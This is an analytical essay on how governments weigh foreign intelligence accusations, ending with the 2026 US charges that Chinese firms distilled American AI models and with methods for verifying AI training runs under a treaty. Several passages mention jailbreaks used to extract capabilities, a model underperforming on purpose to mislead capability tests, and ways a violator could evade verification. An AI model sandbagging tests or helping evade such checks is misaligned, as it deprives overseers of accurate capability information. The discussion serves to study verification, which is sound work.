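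The experience made an emergency measure routine in Washington. The office that clears such releases once received one or two requests a month, but by early 2024, Calabresi found, it sometimes received many more than that in a day. The White House required high-confidence assessments and used releases to address Chinese threats over Taiwan, Iranian arms for the Houthi movement in Yemen, and Hamas's conduct in Gaza. Officials admitted mixed results. Jon Finer, the deputy national security adviser, credited the programme with deterring Russian arms deals with China and Iran, but months of disclosures did not stop North Korea from arming Russia.

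The gain in credibility seems to have been greatest among governments that already leaned towards Washington. Marleku concludes that the disclosures strengthened cohesion among Western allies, though much of that would have come from the invasion itself. Harrington wrote within days of the invasion that nobody could yet know how much the releases had contributed. In the non-aligned countries that Chaudoin and Lim surveyed in October 2024, an American accusation against Russia still had no persuasive effect on average.

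### A hint in Geneva about Volt Typhoon

Western governments and Microsoft gave the name Volt Typhoon to hackers who broke into American infrastructure such as ports, water utilities and power companies. They believe the hackers were working for the Chinese state. Beijing denied this and offered another explanation. *Volt Typhoon* (2024), a report published in China that April, argues that there is too little evidence of state involvement and that the hackers have more in common with ransomware gangs, who lock up a victim's data for money. It accuses US agencies of inventing the story to get larger budgets. In October 2024 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated that Volt Typhoon was "an international ransomware group" in *Spokesperson's Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up* (2024).

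The Chinese case used research by Western security companies, so those companies could check it. One of them, Trellix, accused China's national cybersecurity agency of misrepresenting their work, according to The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research*. Trellix is a Western firm with a commercial interest in pleasing its customers, so C can and should read the original research before accepting the accusation. If a rebuttal misuses its sources, C should count that against the state that issued it.

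Chinese officials reportedly spoke differently about the Volt Typhoon intrusions in private. Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a secret meeting in December 2024, at which the Chinese delegation linked the intrusions to growing American support for Taiwan. A former US official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but said most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission and a warning. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* adds that the meeting was in Geneva and that the admission startled the American officials.

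Beijing had a reason to let Washington know it was behind the hacking. Hackers who can shut down a port will deter the United States from defending Taiwan only if Washington knows China is behind them. The hint was therefore a threat, and not clearly a statement against Beijing's interest. However, Western investigators had already blamed China on technical grounds.

In April 2025 Beijing still publicly denied all involvement in overseas cyber espionage, according to Fidelity's *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*. A public admission would have invited sanctions and embarrassed China in front of neutral governments without adding to the threat.

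The ambiguous Chinese remark in Geneva is much weaker evidence for C than it was for the Americans in the room, because C has only an anonymous American account of it, which is one more claim from the accuser. A could strengthen the account by publishing a transcript, but B would then stop saying such things in private.

### Public and private messages in the Berlin crisis

Costly-signal theory suggests that governments should trust private statements least, since a leader who breaks a private promise faces no angry public. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (*American Political Science Review*, 2018), Katagiri and Min tested this on the crisis of 1958 to 1963 over Western access to Berlin, using more than 18,000 declassified documents. Diplomatic cables recorded what Soviet officials said in private, and a CIA translation service what they said in public. Internal White House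 papers showed how willing the Americans thought Moscow was to use force.

The researchers classified about 1,900 passages by hand and trained a statistical model to classify the rest. They also found 91 hostile acts in newspaper reports, mostly cases of soldiers stopping military convoys. They then estimated how much each additional signal in a week raised the number of White House documents expressing concern. The April 2018 draft of the article gives these long-run effects, counting only statements by senior Soviet officials.

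| One additional signal | Rise in White House documents expressing concern |
|---|---|
| A hostile act | 12 to 15 percent |
| A private threat | 5 to 8 percent |
| A public threat | 2 to 3 percent, too imprecise to distinguish from zero |

Katagiri and Min attribute the order to noise in public statements. Public statements outnumber private ones and address several audiences at once, so their tone varies more and a reader can't easily tell which ones matter. President Kennedy made a similar point in October 1961, when he wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that their private letters could be "free from the polemics" of the Cold War debate.

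The study supports paying attention to remarks like those in Geneva, but it is a limited guide to denials. It covers one crisis and one audience, and it assumes that when Soviet threats and American concern rose in the same week, the threats helped cause the concern. It also measures beliefs about what Moscow would do next. Khrushchev wanted the Americans to believe his threats, whereas a guilty government wants them to disbelieve the charge and may lie about the charge in private as readily as in public.

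### The warning before the Crocus City Hall attack

A government can also dismiss a warning about something it does not know about. On 7 March 2024 the US embassy in Moscow announced that extremists had imminent plans to attack large gatherings in the city, including concerts, and told Americans to avoid crowds for 48 hours. US officials said they had also warned Russian authorities privately, under a policy that requires American agencies to pass on threats to life. On 19 March Putin called such Western statements provocative and compared them to blackmail. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue on the edge of Moscow. A branch of Islamic State claimed the attack.

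Putin's words are a poor guide to what his security services believed. On the day of the embassy's announcement, they reported that they had stopped an Islamic State cell from attacking a Moscow synagogue, so they knew the threat was real. They may have thought they had dealt with it, or that it had passed when the 48 hours ended. The head of the FSB, the domestic security service, later said that the American information had been general but that his officers had acted on it. Unnamed US officials told *The Washington Post* that the United States had named the venue as a possible target. Neither government has published the warning, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

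Moscow could see a motive for a false alarm, since Russia held a presidential election between 15 and 17 March. But it needed little confidence in the warning to justify acting on it. If the chance of an attack on a given hall was one in a thousand before the warning, and the warning was 50 times as likely if an attack was coming as if it was not, the chance rose to about 5 percent. Extra guards would then have been worthwhile if an attack would do more than 21 times as much harm as the guards cost. A government can call a warning blackmail on television and still post guards, and an accuser that wants guards posted should care more about whether the government posts them than about what it says on television.

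### When the government does not know what its laboratory did

This distinction matters for AI because companies train many of the most capable models. B's government knows where its own missiles are, but it may not know how large a private training run was or what the finished model can do. Its denial could then be sincere without being evidence of the facts. The same could be true of Beijing's replies to the 2026 distillation charges, which concern the conduct of companies.

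In that position B's government resembles C, except that it can send officials into the laboratory. Suppose it sees a 5 percent chance that the laboratory crossed the trigger, and A privately gives it evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5. Its estimate rises to 21 percent, which is too low to justify a halt. But if a check costs 1 and catching a real breach early would save B 10, checking is worthwhile whenever the estimate is above 10 percent. Evidence too weak to win C's vote can therefore be strong enough to justify an investigation by B.

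A public accusation can remove that incentive to investigate. B's foreign ministry will probably deny the charge the same day, before anyone has visited the laboratory. If officials then find a breach, the government has to hide the finding or admit that its denial was false. Suppose B would lose 30 if the false denial were exposed, and the finding has a 30 percent chance of leaking. The expected loss of 9 leaves a gain of 1 from catching the breach, which at best offsets the effort of checking. The government would do better not to look, because it could later say truthfully that it had not known.

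A therefore has good reason to warn B privately first and give it time to investigate. B may pass the warning to the laboratory, as Beijing reportedly passed the American briefings to Moscow, and the laboratory may then delete the evidence. A can limit the damage by naming the facility and the dates without revealing how it knows. The risk is greater if the laboratory works for B's army, because the government is then more likely to have known already.

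Ignorance is also a convenient excuse for a guilty government, and C can't see what B's ministers knew. But C can look at how quickly B denied the charge. If the laboratory is private and B rejects the charge within hours, B probably issued the denial as a matter of policy, without investigating. If B answers after three weeks, C can ask who entered the laboratory, which records they examined, and whether the company could have altered those records before the investigators arrived.

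## The 2026 US accusations about how Chinese AI models were trained

Between February and July 2026, US officials accused Chinese companies of using American chips they were not allowed to buy and of distilling American models through disguised accounts. The officials released their conclusions but almost none of the intelligence behind them. The most detailed figures came from Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with the accused firms. Beijing may not have known whether the accusations were true when it rejected them, and neutral governments knew even less.

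The two accusations need different evidence. Banned chips leave traces in shipping records and data centres, while distillation leaves them in the American company's account records and perhaps in the finished model. A government that found the chips would still not know whose outputs the model was trained on.

### DeepSeek's chips and Anthropic's accounts

On 23 February an unnamed senior official said that DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up, had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced. *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official declined to say how the US government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

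The official also said that Washington expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal the American chips. That prediction makes the charge harder to test, because the indicators could be missing whether the charge was true or false. On 24 April, DeepSeek released a preview of a new model that it had adapted for Huawei's chips. This did not settle whether the charge was true, because a company can train a model on one kind of chip and run it on another.

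State C would have trouble estimating the official's motive. Washington was arguing over whether to let Nvidia sell its second most advanced chips to China, and an official who opposed the sales had a reason to make the claim. But the claim also implied that American export controls had failed, which the administration had little reason to publicise. Because the official was anonymous, no particular person would have been embarrassed if the claim had proved false. China's embassy objected to the politicisation of trade and technology but did not address the facts.

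On the same day, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 false accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Moonshot accounted for more than 3.4 million of those exchanges. According to Hamit, Anthropic said Moonshot's operation targeted skills such as coding, data analysis, reasoning and the use of software tools.

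Anthropic can count exchanges on its own service, so its totals are better evidence than an official's unsupported word. They average about 670 exchanges per account, which would not be unusual for a heavy user. The accusation therefore depends on how Anthropic linked the accounts to the three companies and to one another. The totals also measure only access to Claude, and a company could collect millions of answers but train on few of them.

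Anthropic had an interest in being believed. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) points out that Anthropic's announcement presented the activity as a threat to national security and argued for controls on chip exports to China. The unnamed official was repeating Anthropic's and OpenAI's allegations in saying that DeepSeek's model had probably relied on distillation too. C should not count the official and the companies as separate sources unless it learns that the government had its own information.

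### The memorandum and the cable

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal agencies a memorandum accusing actors based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* describes the alleged method, in which the actors used proxy accounts to avoid detection and extracted the models' capabilities with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Kratsios promised to share intelligence about these campaigns with American AI companies.

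In a cable dated the next day, the State Department told American diplomats around the world to raise concerns about distillation with their host governments. It mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to Satter, reporting for Reuters, the cable's stated purpose was to warn of the risks of using distilled models and "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up and outreach". The department claimed that distilled models matched American ones on selected tests without reproducing their full performance, and that distillation removed safety protections.

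A foreign ministry could learn from the cable what Washington wanted. The cable was partly a warning to customers about a competitor's products, and American companies would gain if the customers listened. The passages Satter quotes contain claims about distilled models but no evidence that the three companies had made such models.

Washington also sent Beijing a diplomatic message, but the White House had already made its accusation public and the Chinese embassy had called it "baseless". Officials in Beijing who investigated and found a problem would have had to contradict their own embassy.

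### The charge against Moonshot

On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The company said only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were better overall. On 22 July Kratsios wrote on X, "We have information", and said Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes his claim that Moonshot had also built an internal platform for switching quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection.

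According to Quartz, Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers containing Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and of accessing GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He stated the acquisition and the access as facts and applied "likely" only to the purpose. He did not say that the chips in Thailand had trained K3.

Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 was trained on Fable's outputs. The US government had released its conclusion but withheld the supporting material, as it had with its 2022 claim about a Russian propaganda film. Neutral governments could not tell whether the conclusion was based on an intercepted message, an informant's report, Anthropic's account records or an analyst's inference from K3's behaviour.

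The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on television that the government could sanction foreign models if it found they were stealing from American companies. On 22 July he wrote that sanctions were "on the table". The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who told NDTV that he had no inside information, noted that Washington first reserved the right to punish distillation and then announced a case of it. That order is consistent with either an investigation that had just finished or a search for a pretext.

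### How Moonshot and Beijing answered

Reports differ on when Moonshot denied the charge. On 21 July Huang Zhenxin, its head of enterprise business, made the company's first public comments since the launch. *China's Moonshot AI Responds to Elon Musk's Grok 4.5 Claim* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he credited K3's performance to three of Moonshot's own techniques. Kratsios made his accusation a day later, so Huang's comments could have addressed suspicions already circulating online, but not the accusation itself. Hamit and SiliconANGLE both reported on 23 July that the company had not responded. That same day a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied to Kratsios on X, joking, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS," and giving the release dates of Fable and K3.

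China's Commerce Ministry gave the fullest official reply, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said the American accusations and threats "lack any actual evidence", have no legal basis and amount to a double standard. It said the US government had ignored the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

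The ministry called the accusations baseless and criticized the lack of evidence, but it did not explicitly deny that Moonshot had trained on Claude's outputs. CSET reads the statement as a flat rejection of the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models, though the wording seems to me slightly more careful than that. Avoiding an explicit denial would make sense if the ministry did not know what the company had done.

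The double-standard argument is about whether distillation is wrong and has little bearing on whether it happened. If anything, it supports the factual part of the charge, because if distillation is as common as the ministry said, C should start with a higher estimate of the probability that Moonshot had done some.

Fudan University's analysis responded to the April memorandum and Anthropic's February report. It was dated 20 May, so it could not address K3. It points out that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built the models Alpaca and Vicuna using material from OpenAI's GPT models. It also cites Cursor, an American coding tool, which introduced its Composer 2 model in March without saying that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A Cursor co-founder admitted this after developers noticed a Kimi label in the software.

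The Cursor example is embarrassing but a poor match for the American charge, because Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to build on, whereas Anthropic says Moonshot used false accounts to access a closed model. Alpaca and Vicuna are closer comparisons, though they were published university research.

Fudan University also makes two remarks that help the American case. It complains that when Chinese companies "follow this same path" they are accused of theft, which comes close to accepting that they do follow it. It then says that American measures against distillation could suddenly make late-stage training more expensive and cause a shortage of good synthetic data, which is training material written by models. The measures would have that effect only if developers had been relying on distillation. The university does not speak for Moonshot, but it had no wish to help Washington, so I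 would give these remarks more weight than the ministry's denial.

### Whether there was time to distil Fable

Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, argued that Moonshot could not have collected enough data from Fable, trained a model and released it in the two weeks after 1 July. But Fable had first launched in June. Vector Engineering Lab's *Claude Fable*, a page on a small technical site, reports that Anthropic withdrew the model three days after that launch because a US directive had barred foreign nationals from using it. SiliconANGLE also mentions that officials had stopped Anthropic from releasing Fable over security concerns. Fable was therefore publicly available for about three days in June and two weeks in July before Moonshot announced K3. While Fable was offline, Moonshot could have kept training on any answers it had collected in June.

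Moonshot could have collected 3.4 million exchanges, the number Anthropic attributed to it in February, in just 15 days at fewer than three a second. That is a modest rate when spread over thousands of accounts.

Xian was right to ridicule the idea of training a model of K3's size from scratch in that time, but Kratsios had said only that Moonshot distilled Fable for K3's "development". Developers usually train a model on a huge body of text, then refine it with a much smaller set of chosen examples. Moonshot could have done most of the training before June and used Fable's answers in the final refinement.

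The amounts of text involved also suggest that any use of Fable came late in training. Huang said that one of Moonshot's techniques made 20 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, as useful as 40 trillion. If 3.4 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would contain 6.8 billion tokens, about 0.03 percent of 20 trillion. That amount could affect the last stage of training but would make little difference in the first.

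Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, raised a stronger objection than the one about timing. He said on a podcast that distillation was becoming less useful as Chinese models approached the leading ones and as developers relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. If imitation were enough, he argued, anyone could catch up with K3 by training on its outputs. His argument is a good reason to doubt that Fable explains K3's ability, but a weaker reason to doubt that Moonshot used Fable at all.

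A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally by April or May. Nobody has verified this. If it is true, Fable could not have been a source for the version being tested then, but Moonshot could have kept refining the model until July.

Chinese state media blurred the same distinction in the other direction. Science and Technology Daily's *Kimi K3 Distillation Claim Exposes U.S. Politicians' AI Blind Spot* (2026), published on 4 August, argued that K3 could not have reached its level "through distillation alone". It quoted Lambert's criticism of people who think Chinese laboratories make good models "only" because of theft. Both statements could be true even if Moonshot had distilled Fable. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that several researchers instead objected to the word "theft",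 because nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

### What K3's answers and published weights could show

Soon after the release, people shared a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude, made by Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis finding that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper*, a post on the personal blog ignacyr (2026), puts the share at 15 percent.

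A model could pick up the name innocently from the many conversations with Claude on the public internet. Greenblatt's result is still reasonable evidence that K3 learned from Claude's outputs in some way, but it is much weaker evidence that K3 learned from Fable's. Users had noticed the same behaviour in Kimi K2.5 in January, as reported in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, and Fable was not publicly available then.

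Suppose C starts with the estimates below for three possibilities, and thinks K3 would be equally likely to call itself Claude whether it had learned from Fable or from older Claude models.

| What Moonshot did | C's estimate before | Chance that K3 would call itself Claude | C's estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained K3 partly on Fable's outputs | 15 percent | 80 percent | 27 percent |
| Used outputs from older Claude models only | 35 percent | 80 percent | 62 percent |
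| Used no Claude outputs, except by accident | 50 percent | 10 percent | 11 percent |

On these figures, C is 89 percent confident that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, which supports Anthropic's February complaint. C is only 27 percent confident in Kratsios's claim about Fable. The estimate for Fable rose because the innocent explanation became less likely, while the odds of Fable relative to the older models did not change.

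Bessent talked about watermarks, which are faint statistical patterns that a developer can plant in a model's outputs. Traces of a watermark unique to Fable could distinguish it from the older models, which the name "Claude" cannot do. Kratsios offered no such evidence when he made his charge.

On 27 July Moonshot published K3's weights (its parameters) in files totalling 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Outsiders with enough hardware could now repeat Greenblatt's measurement on their own copy instead of relying on Moonshot's service. They could also confirm that the company had built an unusual architecture. But the weights do not show which texts or chips were used to produce them, and a company can train a new architecture on someone else's outputs.

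Moonshot released a technical report at the same time. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* notes that the company had not disclosed K3's training data or methods at launch. *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes on the report, describes how Moonshot refined the model with chosen examples, trained nine specialised versions by reinforcement learning and then distilled several teachers into one. Moonshot therefore acknowledged using distillation, but distilling one's own models is ordinary practice. The dispute is about where the chosen examples came from, and readers have only the company's word that the report left nothing out.

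Tests of K3's abilities did not settle the question either. On 23 July the British and American government AI testing institutes published a joint evaluation that found K3's cyber skills well below those of other leading models. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* says this gap and a similar one in mathematics could suggest distillation. They could equally mean that Moonshot had concentrated on coding. A week earlier, K3's high scores had aroused suspicion. If high and low scores both count as signs of distillation, neither can be strong evidence of it.

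### The chips in Thailand

None of the evidence about K3's answers helps establish which chips Moonshot used. Moonshot has not said what hardware it used to build K3, though it is a partner of Huawei, according to Fortune (2026). It would have had good reason to publicize training K3 on Chinese chips, so its silence is mildly suspicious. But it could have used older Nvidia chips bought legally, or wanted to keep its suppliers secret from competitors.

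Chinese companies may well have obtained American chips through Thailand before. US prosecutors had described a scheme in which a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro worked with an unnamed South-East Asian company to divert Nvidia chips to China. In May, Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said that the company was based in Bangkok and that Alibaba was one of the final customers. Reuters' *Thailand's SiamAI Denies Exporting US AI Servers to China* (2026) reported that SiamAI, a Bangkok firm, denied exporting AI servers to China.

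The prosecution makes the alleged route more plausible, which gives C a reason to raise its prior for the chip charge, but it is not evidence that Moonshot used that route. It has one advantage over a post on X, because prosecutors have to show their evidence to a defendant who can challenge it.

The law may also treat buying a server differently from using one over the internet. Washington barred the sale of Blackwell chips to Chinese companies. In November, the Commerce Department introduced a rule requiring data centres worldwide to get its approval before supplying large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. If it needed a new rule to control this, Moonshot may not have broken any American rule by using GB300s in Thailand in July. C could therefore accept everything Kratsios said about Thailand and still doubt that there had been a violation.

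### What Thailand and other governments did

Thailand was unusually well placed for a neutral state to check the charge against Moonshot, because it could have sent officials into its own data centres to look for the servers. It does not seem to have answered the charge in public. In August its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, said that Thailand would stay neutral in the AI race, according to The Standard. The Lowy Institute's *Thailand's semiconductor plan has a Washington problem* argues that Bangkok has not aligned itself closely enough with American economic-security policy.

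Thailand wants American chips and Chinese customers for its data centres. In May its Board of Investment approved three data-centre and hosting projects worth 913 billion baht, and they will need the chips. Chinese customers have driven much of the industry's growth, according to an executive of a Chinese company quoted in UDN's *美國收緊AI晶片管制*. The Thai government would therefore have had good reason to say nothing whether or not it believed Kratsios.

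Washington then acted without waiting for Thailand to be persuaded. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which it said posed a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. A week later it added Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre firm, and its Bangkok subsidiary to its Entity List, which restricts companies' access to American technology. By 26 November Nvidia had stopped server shipments to the four South-East Asian countries while it worked out how to comply, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*.

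Kirida Bhaopichitr, Thailand's vice minister for commerce, responded that the government would scrutinise data centres that import advanced chips and act against any that re-exported them. She said that Thailand would have to talk to Washington "to make sure that the chips are coming". Malaysia's trade minister said that companies wanting to stay in the market must follow American rules, and Singapore planned to negotiate trusted access. Because all three governments were responding to the possible loss of supplies, their cooperation gives other states very little evidence of whether they believe that Moonshot trained a model in Thailand.

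China's foreign and commerce ministries condemned the November rule, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*. The foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security. Neither the rule nor the Megaspeed listing depends on the claim about Fable, so they are not further evidence for it.

Britain, an American ally, had helped test K3's cyber skills, so other governments had an assessment from more than one country. But the test did not examine how Moonshot had made the model.

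### How much weight the charge deserves

Kratsios risked little by making his charge. It could have annoyed Beijing two months before an expected meeting between President Trump and President Xi, but a false charge would have annoyed Beijing just as much, so his willingness to take that risk does not show that he was honest. He was also unlikely to be caught if the charge was false, because Moonshot would find it very hard to prove that no answer from Fable had entered its training data.

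The commercial motive was strong. Bank of America's analysts calculated that K3 cost about half as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and American companies were increasingly choosing cheaper models. The political motive was less simple. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in February and officials had held back Fable, so the administration was unlikely to be defending the company out of goodwill, but it could still have wanted to hurt Moonshot for other reasons.

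Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was asked that week whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's GPT systems. He said it was too early to tell, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. OpenAI would have gained from a new accusation, and nobody could easily have disproved one. His restraint therefore makes OpenAI's earlier complaint about DeepSeek a little more believable, but it doesn't support the claim about Fable.

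Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, thanked Kratsios for speaking out. C should be careful about treating her thanks as confirmation. Kratsios had promised in April to share intelligence with American AI companies, and Anthropic was working with the government on the problem. Either one might have got its information from the other, in which case both statements would have the same source. The screenshot of K3 calling itself Claude was also circulating before Kratsios posted. If it prompted his conclusion, his statement would add nothing to the evidence C had already counted.

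The record of earlier American claims helps only a little in judging these accusations. The February charge about DeepSeek remains unsettled, so it counts neither for nor against Washington. Servers, like the containers on the Chinese ship Yinhe, can be moved before anyone looks for them, so the failed search of that ship in 1993 is a fair reason for caution about the chip claim, though it has almost no bearing on the claim about Fable.

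After hearing that K3 called itself Claude, C was 27 percent confident that Moonshot had used Fable. For Kratsios's word to raise that to 75 percent, C would have to give it a likelihood ratio of about 8, which means believing that Washington would make such a charge no more than 12 percent of the time if it were false. The earlier figures for an accuser that may be driven by commercial rivalry give a ratio of about 3, which would raise C's confidence to 52 percent. That might justify an inquiry, but not support for sanctions if C wanted to be 75 percent sure first.

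The only formal inquiry that officials announced in July was run by the United States, which had made the accusations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security was investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies had gained access to advanced American chips, according to The Information's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* (2026). An official described talks about adding Moonshot to the Entity List as preliminary. The bureau can demand records from American exporters that no foreign ministry could obtain. But if it listed Moonshot without disclosing those records, China would again have only Washington's word.

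## What evidence about AI training should change a government's mind

A charge that a laboratory crossed a training trigger combines several claims, like the American charges against Moonshot. A data centre must exist and hold enough chips, someone must have used them for a large enough training run, and the finished model may have to show a certain capability. C should ask which of these claims A's evidence supports.

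| Claim | What A could release | Who could check it without A | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre exists | Satellite pictures, estimates of power use | Anyone who can buy commercial images | The building has another purpose, or is an empty shell |
| It holds certain chips | Shipping records, serial numbers | The chip maker and the host government | Someone forged the papers, or resold or moved the chips |
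| A run of a given size took place | Server logs, power readings, insider testimony | Inspectors, if B admits them | Someone invented the logs, or the chips were doing other work |
| A model has a given capability | Test results | Anyone, if B's laboratory publishes the weights | The model had seen the answers, or underperformed on purpose |
| A model was distilled | Account records, planted answers | Anyone, for traces in published weights | The model learned the same answers from public text |

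The existence of a data centre is the easiest claim to check, but it proves the least, because owning one breaks no rule.

### Finding the data centre and its chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews how well outsiders can find AI hardware. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Analysts recognise them mainly by their cooling equipment. C can find such sites without A's help by comparing commercial satellite images with building permits and company documents.

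Smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more ordinary buildings to rule out. Suppose analysts are looking for one hidden data centre among 1,000 buildings, with a method that flags 95 percent of data centres and 1 percent of everything else. The method is 95 times as likely to flag a data centre as another building (a likelihood ratio of 95), but the analysts should still expect about ten false alarms, so a flagged building has only a 9 percent chance of being the data centre. Among 10,000 buildings, the chance would be 1 percent. A picture of a suspicious building should therefore count for little unless A explains what led it to that building.

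B could also hide the chips underground or under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) assesses whether heat, sound or visual surveillance would reveal clusters of chips on the seabed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that few companies know how to build such a site. B would therefore have to involve outsiders who might talk.

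Heavy power use shows that a site is busy, but not whether it is training AI. A cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary cloud service can draw as much electricity as a training run. The host government can read the meter, while everyone else has to estimate power use from cooling equipment and infrared images.

More is publicly known about who owns AI chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research organisation Epoch AI of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to their owners, but identified the buildings housing just 15 percent of the total. It was looking for large sites, so a government that searched harder would find more. Still, 1 percent of the world's chips would fill 20 data centres of the smallest size that satellites can reliably find.

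Records of new chips could be much better, because so few companies make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think it feasible to follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. But if A is the United States, most of the companies that hold the records are American or from places friendly to Washington, so C would be checking A's claim against records that A might influence. The host government can check independently by entering the building and counting the chips.

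Shipping records also show only where a chip went, which may not be where it is now. Baker and colleagues suggest giving chips identifiers that are hard to copy and checking the paperwork with inspections and cameras. These measures would make forgery harder, but B would have to agree to them before the dispute began.

### Whether a large training run took place

Even a correct count of the chips leaves the size of a training run uncertain. Suppose the laboratory in B has 10,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 100 days they could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the trigger is a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the laboratory crossed it only if it used at least 58 percent of that capacity on one model. It could have kept every chip busy for 100 days and stayed below the trigger by using half of them to serve customers. Chip counts and power readings give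 C only an upper limit on the size of the run, so C needs other evidence to establish the actual size.

Baker and colleagues, in a working paper that had not yet been through formal peer review, describe six largely independent "layers" of verification that could supply this evidence. Three are technical:

- security features inside AI chips that record what the chips do
- network taps that intercept the data passing between chips
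- sensors that measure power use and similar signals, combined with rerunning part of the declared work

The other three layers rely mainly on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A's accusation comes from national intelligence. Baker and colleagues note that states can gather such intelligence without the other side's cooperation, but list as one disadvantage that it is "harder for third parties to verify".

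Rerunning part of the training is the hardest of these checks to pass with invented records. A laboratory saves copies of its model at intervals during training. Inspectors pick a stretch between two consecutive copies at random, repeat the training from the first copy, and check whether the result matches the second. If 5 percent of the stretches were false, inspectors who checked 50 of them would find at least one false stretch 92 percent of the time. This tests only the runs the laboratory has declared, so inspectors must also check that the declared work accounts for all the computing the chips could have done.

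That accounting has a margin of error. If the margin were 10 percent, a violator could hide 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in each cluster of 10,000 chips over 100 days. That is below the trigger of 2 × 10²⁵, but six clusters working together could secretly exceed it. Baker and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that violators could probably get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress on them.

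A might instead release server logs that its spies copied from the laboratory. A log is a text file that A could have written or altered, and B could refute it only by showing its real logs. C can test the file against facts that a forger would have struggled to learn. If the log shows the chips stopping for 40 minutes one night, and the local electricity company privately confirms a 40-minute fault, the log becomes much more credible. Matching a power cut that newspapers had reported would add little credibility.

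People who worked on the run can describe what the equipment was for. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a secret run, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one would report it. If B used only 30 carefully chosen people, that chance would fall to 26 percent. Baker and colleagues also expect projects to need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the work, which would make this evidence scarcer.

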